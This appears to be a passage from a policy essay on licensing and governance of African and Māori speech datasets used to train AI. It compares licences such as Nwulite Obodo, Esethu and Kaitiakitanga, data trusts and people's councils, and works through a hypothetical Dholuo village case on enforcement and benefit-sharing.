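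Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains that the terms of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License depend on the user's country. Users in any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income pay nothing, but must credit the source and share adapted versions under the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first give the dataset's provider a benefit that the provider has chosen, such as money, computing time, training or a part in developing the product. According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically and regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days. The licence's designers also offer a "split sheet" on which contributors write down at the start who did what and what percentage each should get.

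The first dataset to use the licence was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people in Kenya speak. Contributors took part in workshops on how to share the recordings and chose the licence themselves. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* page lists a speaker code, age group and county for each recording. A contributor who has kept her code could therefore find her own recordings, which most data subjects cannot do.

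In April 2026 Tarkowski described Nwulite Obodo as one licence applied to one dataset, but by then a few other datasets were using it too. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bamun-French Parallel Corpus* (2025) uses it for translated texts from Cameroon, and Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) uses it for clips from Ugandan radio. Both collections are small, and the Bamun file is under 100 kilobytes. The institute's *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026), made from one man's recordings, carries the same licence but also forbids users to share the data again. The licence itself allows resharing, so a user who read only the licence would not know about the ban.

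There seems to be no public record of a company paying a benefit under the licence, or of a court enforcing it. The licence does not oblige the provider to consult the speakers about the benefit, so they depend on the provider's goodwill. Tarkowski points out that the World Bank classes China as a developing country, so Alibaba could use the recordings for free while a small charity in Portugal would owe a benefit. Even if the World Bank reclassified China, users there would have five years before they owed a benefit.

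The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, makes research use free for everyone and charges businesses a fee for commercial use, which can be waived for African businesses. A business counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in Africa, or if its largest shareholding is African. A start-up in Bangladesh therefore has to pay the fee, as Chinese companies do.

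The dataset's creators must spend all proceeds on producing more data in isiXhosa or, if they agree, another African language. The first dataset contains ten hours of speech from eight people, who received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate. None of the eight has a personal claim on later fees, although they might get more paid recording work.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could turn the ten hours into 893 within a year, but their stated assumptions do not support this. They assume monthly revenue of 1% of the original cost, rising by 20% each quarter, which comes to about 16% over twelve months. That would fund another 1.6 hours if recording costs stay the same. The licence may still be a good idea, but it is unlikely to pay for itself at that rate.

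### What Māori organisations control

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that refused to hand its recordings to technology companies, has written what it calls *Kaitiakitanga* (roughly, guardianship) licences. Kukutai reports that anyone who wants to use Te Hiku's language tools must sign a binding agreement not to use them for purposes such as surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku runs the tools as an online service, so it can presumably cut off a user who breaks the agreement without first going to court, which it could not do if it had shared a dataset as a download.

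The agreement binds only people who sign it. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku's own archive has about 1,000 hours. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that an American translation company also bypassed Te Hiku by asking speakers and academics directly for voice recordings. Te Hiku called this data theft, although speakers who sell recordings of their own voices are not stealing, whatever the effect on the language.

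A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content and puts the wording inside each image, report or video so that it cannot easily get lost (Digital.govt.nz, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*). Māori groups are also building their own infrastructure, including a network that will let Māori organisations store data on a system independent of the government (Mathieson, 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*).

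Many Indigenous groups also refer to the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. A related set of Māori principles, which BIOSCI738's *Respectful Handling of Data* reproduces for students, includes the rule that weaker consent calls for stronger governance. This rule would apply to old radio recordings whose speakers nobody can now trace.

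A forum could use principles like these to decide what to look for, but the principles do not create a forum. The same is true of the digital labels that communities attach to cultural records, such as the Passamaquoddy tribe's 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that the labels have no legal force. They could gain some practical force if a funder refused to pay for research that ignored them.

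New Zealand also has a good example of giving data subjects a benefit other than payment. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Māori data platform called Te Whata gave tribes access to vaccination rates, which they used to decide which neighbourhoods to visit. Government agencies supplied the figures, which they had collected from Māori.

### Trusts, payments and people's councils

In a data trust, trustees manage rights over data for a group of beneficiaries, and the law requires them to act in the beneficiaries' interest. The trustees could keep a record of who uses the data, negotiate fees and sue companies that break the terms. If the trustees did their job badly, the beneficiaries could take them to court. In principle, this arrangement meets all five requirements.

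Data trusts are hard to fund. A trust that spends $60,000 a year on staff and lawyers and earns $20,000 in fees needs another $40,000, and whoever supplies it will gain influence over the trustees. This is probably why trusts for AI training data remain rare. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, suggests a member-owned data cooperative instead. It would also need money, but its members could vote out the managers.

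Paying people when they supply data usually ends the relationship after a single payment. Paying them whenever someone uses the data requires good records and a legal claim, but Running Wolf told Context that companies have no legal duty to compensate communities for their data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Those authors and publishers had registered copyrights and a court that would hear them, while most people whose speech trains a model have neither.

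A more radical proposal is to create people's councils, local assemblies where people affected by an AI system would have an equal say in questioning and challenging its decisions. Councils dealing with the same subject could send delegates to a regional council and recall them at any time. One model is the patients' councils through which users of psychiatric services made doctors take their accounts seriously.

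An AI company can stay away from a council that passes judgement on it and carry on as before, which is a weakness of the idea. In another precedent, from 1976, management at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, rejected its workers' detailed plan to make products such as heat pumps and wind turbines instead of weapons. The council proposal becomes much stronger if a regulator has to act on a council's findings. A council, like an ombudsman, could then rely on someone else to impose the consequences.

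| Instrument | Finding out | Standing | Forum | Remedy | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset records | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Data protection law | Partly | Individuals | Regulators and courts | Yes for records, rarely for models | No |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Partly | Dataset provider | Courts | Loss of licence | From users in rich countries |
| Esethu licence | Partly | Dataset's creators | Courts | Contract claim | Through new data work |
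| Kaitiakitanga licence | For users who sign | Te Hiku Media | Courts | Loss of access | Through language tools |
| CARE principles | No | No | No | No | A goal only |
| Data trust | If trustees keep track | Trustees | Courts | Yes | If the trust's rules include it |
| Payment on collection | No | No | No | No | Once |
| People's council | No | Anyone affected | The council | No | No |

### A village's recordings in a commercial model

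Suppose 200 villagers in western Kenya each record half an hour of Dholuo. They form an association that holds the rights and licenses the recordings to a Kenyan university under Nwulite Obodo terms. A researcher there puts the files on a public website and forgets to include the licence. An American company downloads them, uses them to train a voice assistant, and sells it to banks.

The association first has to find out whether the assistant learned from the recordings. Nobody can recognise a neighbour's voice in it, because it has learned from thousands of speakers. A download log would be the best evidence, if the website required users to register. The association could also have included a few invented place names in the recorded sentences as a test. If the assistant spells these names correctly and they appear nowhere else, it almost certainly learned from the recordings.

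The association has standing because it granted the licence. If the villagers had signed everything over to the university, only the university could complain about a breach, and it might prefer to keep quiet about its researcher's mistake. Any villager the company could identify from her recording would also have her own data protection claim.

Several forums could hear the complaints, but the company is hard to bring before most of them. Kenya's data commissioner can take up the personal data complaint. A Kenyan court can hear the licence claim, but if the company has no office or property in Kenya, the association may have to sue in the United States. The university is much easier to bring before a forum, and it broke the terms by failing to check where the recipient was before sending the data abroad. The association might therefore win against the university but get nothing from the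 company that made the money.

The remedy depends on how the claim is framed. If the association claims breach of the licence, the company can reply that it never saw the licence and so never agreed to it. The association would then have to rely on copyright in the recordings, and courts have not settled when training a model on copied material needs permission. If the association wins, it can ask the company to delete the files, retrain the model or pay. If the recordings trained a separate Dholuo adapter, the company could easily delete it, but its banking product would stop working in Dholuo, so it would have a good reason to pay instead.

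If the two sides settled for $40,000, the villagers' split sheet would give 70% to the speakers, 20% to the people who organised and transcribed the recordings, and 10% to the association. Each speaker would receive $140 for half an hour's work, more than a low-wage earner in Kenya made in a month in 2023. Without the split sheet, the association would have to settle the shares after the money arrived, when everyone would have a reason to claim they had done more.

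Most of this trouble started with one upload. The villagers could have reduced the risk by putting the licence inside every file, as the New Zealand lab does, and by requiring the university to report each new recipient.

### Who speaks for a community?

The association represents 200 people, but its terms affect a language with five million speakers. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Data Justice in Practice*, warn developers that people belong to several communities at once and that members of a community differ in power and interests. The association's chair might be a landowner who gives the transcription work to relatives. Women might do most of the recording but have little say over the money.

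For ordinary speech, the association can simply reply that it licenses its own members' recordings and claims no authority over anyone else's. Another group of Dholuo speakers can offer different terms. This reply does not work for material that concerns other people, such as a family's genealogy, which many Māori regard as sacred, because the seller's relatives also have an interest in it.

A veto can also hurt a community's poorest members. If an American company offers a Māori speaker good money to read the news aloud, her community should need a strong reason to stop her, and general concern for the language is hardly enough. It seems fair to let individuals decide about ordinary speech and to give the community a say over sacred or shared knowledge. The association also needs to be accountable, through elections, published accounts and a right for members to withdraw their recordings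 from future licences.

### Do restrictions starve local researchers of data?

When Okorie, Omino and their colleagues began to argue for a new licence, some of the strongest resistance came from open-data advocates, who feared it would close off a shared resource. The worry has some basis. A researcher in Kampala who wants to combine ten datasets under ten licences may find that two of the licences conflict and a third forbids sharing the result. CIPIT describes the favoured recipient under the Nwulite Obodo licence as a citizen and resident of a developing country, so a Kenyan doctoral student in Berlin might have to offer a benefit in return for using Kenyan recordings.

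Omino replies that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Mann noticed a double standard in the forums on data for development. Participants argued that public data belongs to society and should be shared freely, but that private companies needed a business reason to share theirs. Under that standard, African governments and charities would give data for free to companies that keep their own.

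Restrictions can also help local researchers by making data available that would otherwise be withheld. Rajab and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its creators did not release them because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who made the data.

Still, every new licence adds to the confusion. Two or three standard licences that allow free research use everywhere and require payment for commercial use would resolve most of this objection. Funders would have to cooperate, because according to Okorie, many of them require African projects to release data without conditions, which prevents communities from choosing other terms.

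### Are small payments worth the trouble?

Every payment has a cost, because someone has to find the person, check her identity and send the money. If a company pays an amount P to N people and each payment costs c, then each person receives:

P ÷ N − c

In the village example, $28,000 went to 200 speakers. If each payment cost $5 to send, each speaker would receive $135 instead of $140, and the payments would still be worth making. Now suppose a company copied recordings of a million people from the web and paid $1 million for them. Each person's share would be $1, which is less than the $5 it would cost to send.

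The objection therefore holds for data copied from very large numbers of people, but not for small, known groups. Such groups can also make a measurable contribution. By training a speech model on recordings from four of the eight isiXhosa speakers, Rajab and colleagues cut its word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, although they tested this on only 40 minutes of speech from two of the others. When individual shares are tiny, a common fund for local speech tools or translators is a better use of the money. Pooling the money reduces transfer costs, but someone still has to run the fund and answer for how it spends the money.

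### Can a poor state enforce anything against a foreign firm?

Kenya's data protection act limits fines to five million shillings, about $39,000, or 1% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. In the EU the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large AI company could treat a Kenyan fine as a minor business expense, but an order to stop collecting data or to delete it can cost the company much more.

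Nigeria's size gave its regulator some bargaining power with Meta. In April 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million penalty against the company in a case that included WhatsApp's handling of Nigerians' data. Meta had warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. That was a serious threat to Nigerians who run businesses on those platforms, but Meta would also have lost one of Africa's largest markets.

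A small state has much less leverage than a large one, particularly over a company that copies material in a local language from the web and sells nothing to the people who speak it. Native American tribes have a similar problem, since they can restrict data collection on their reservations but not outside them. The most effective rules for such cases would apply where the company sells its product. If a company had to show European or American regulators where its speech data came from and on what terms, a village association in Kenya could use that record without first proving that its recordings were used to train the model.

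Governments in poor countries can still regulate the institutions under their jurisdiction. Kenya could require every university that receives public research money to keep a list of who obtained its datasets and to give that list, on request, to the people whose data they contain. This would cost little and would not require any foreign company's agreement.
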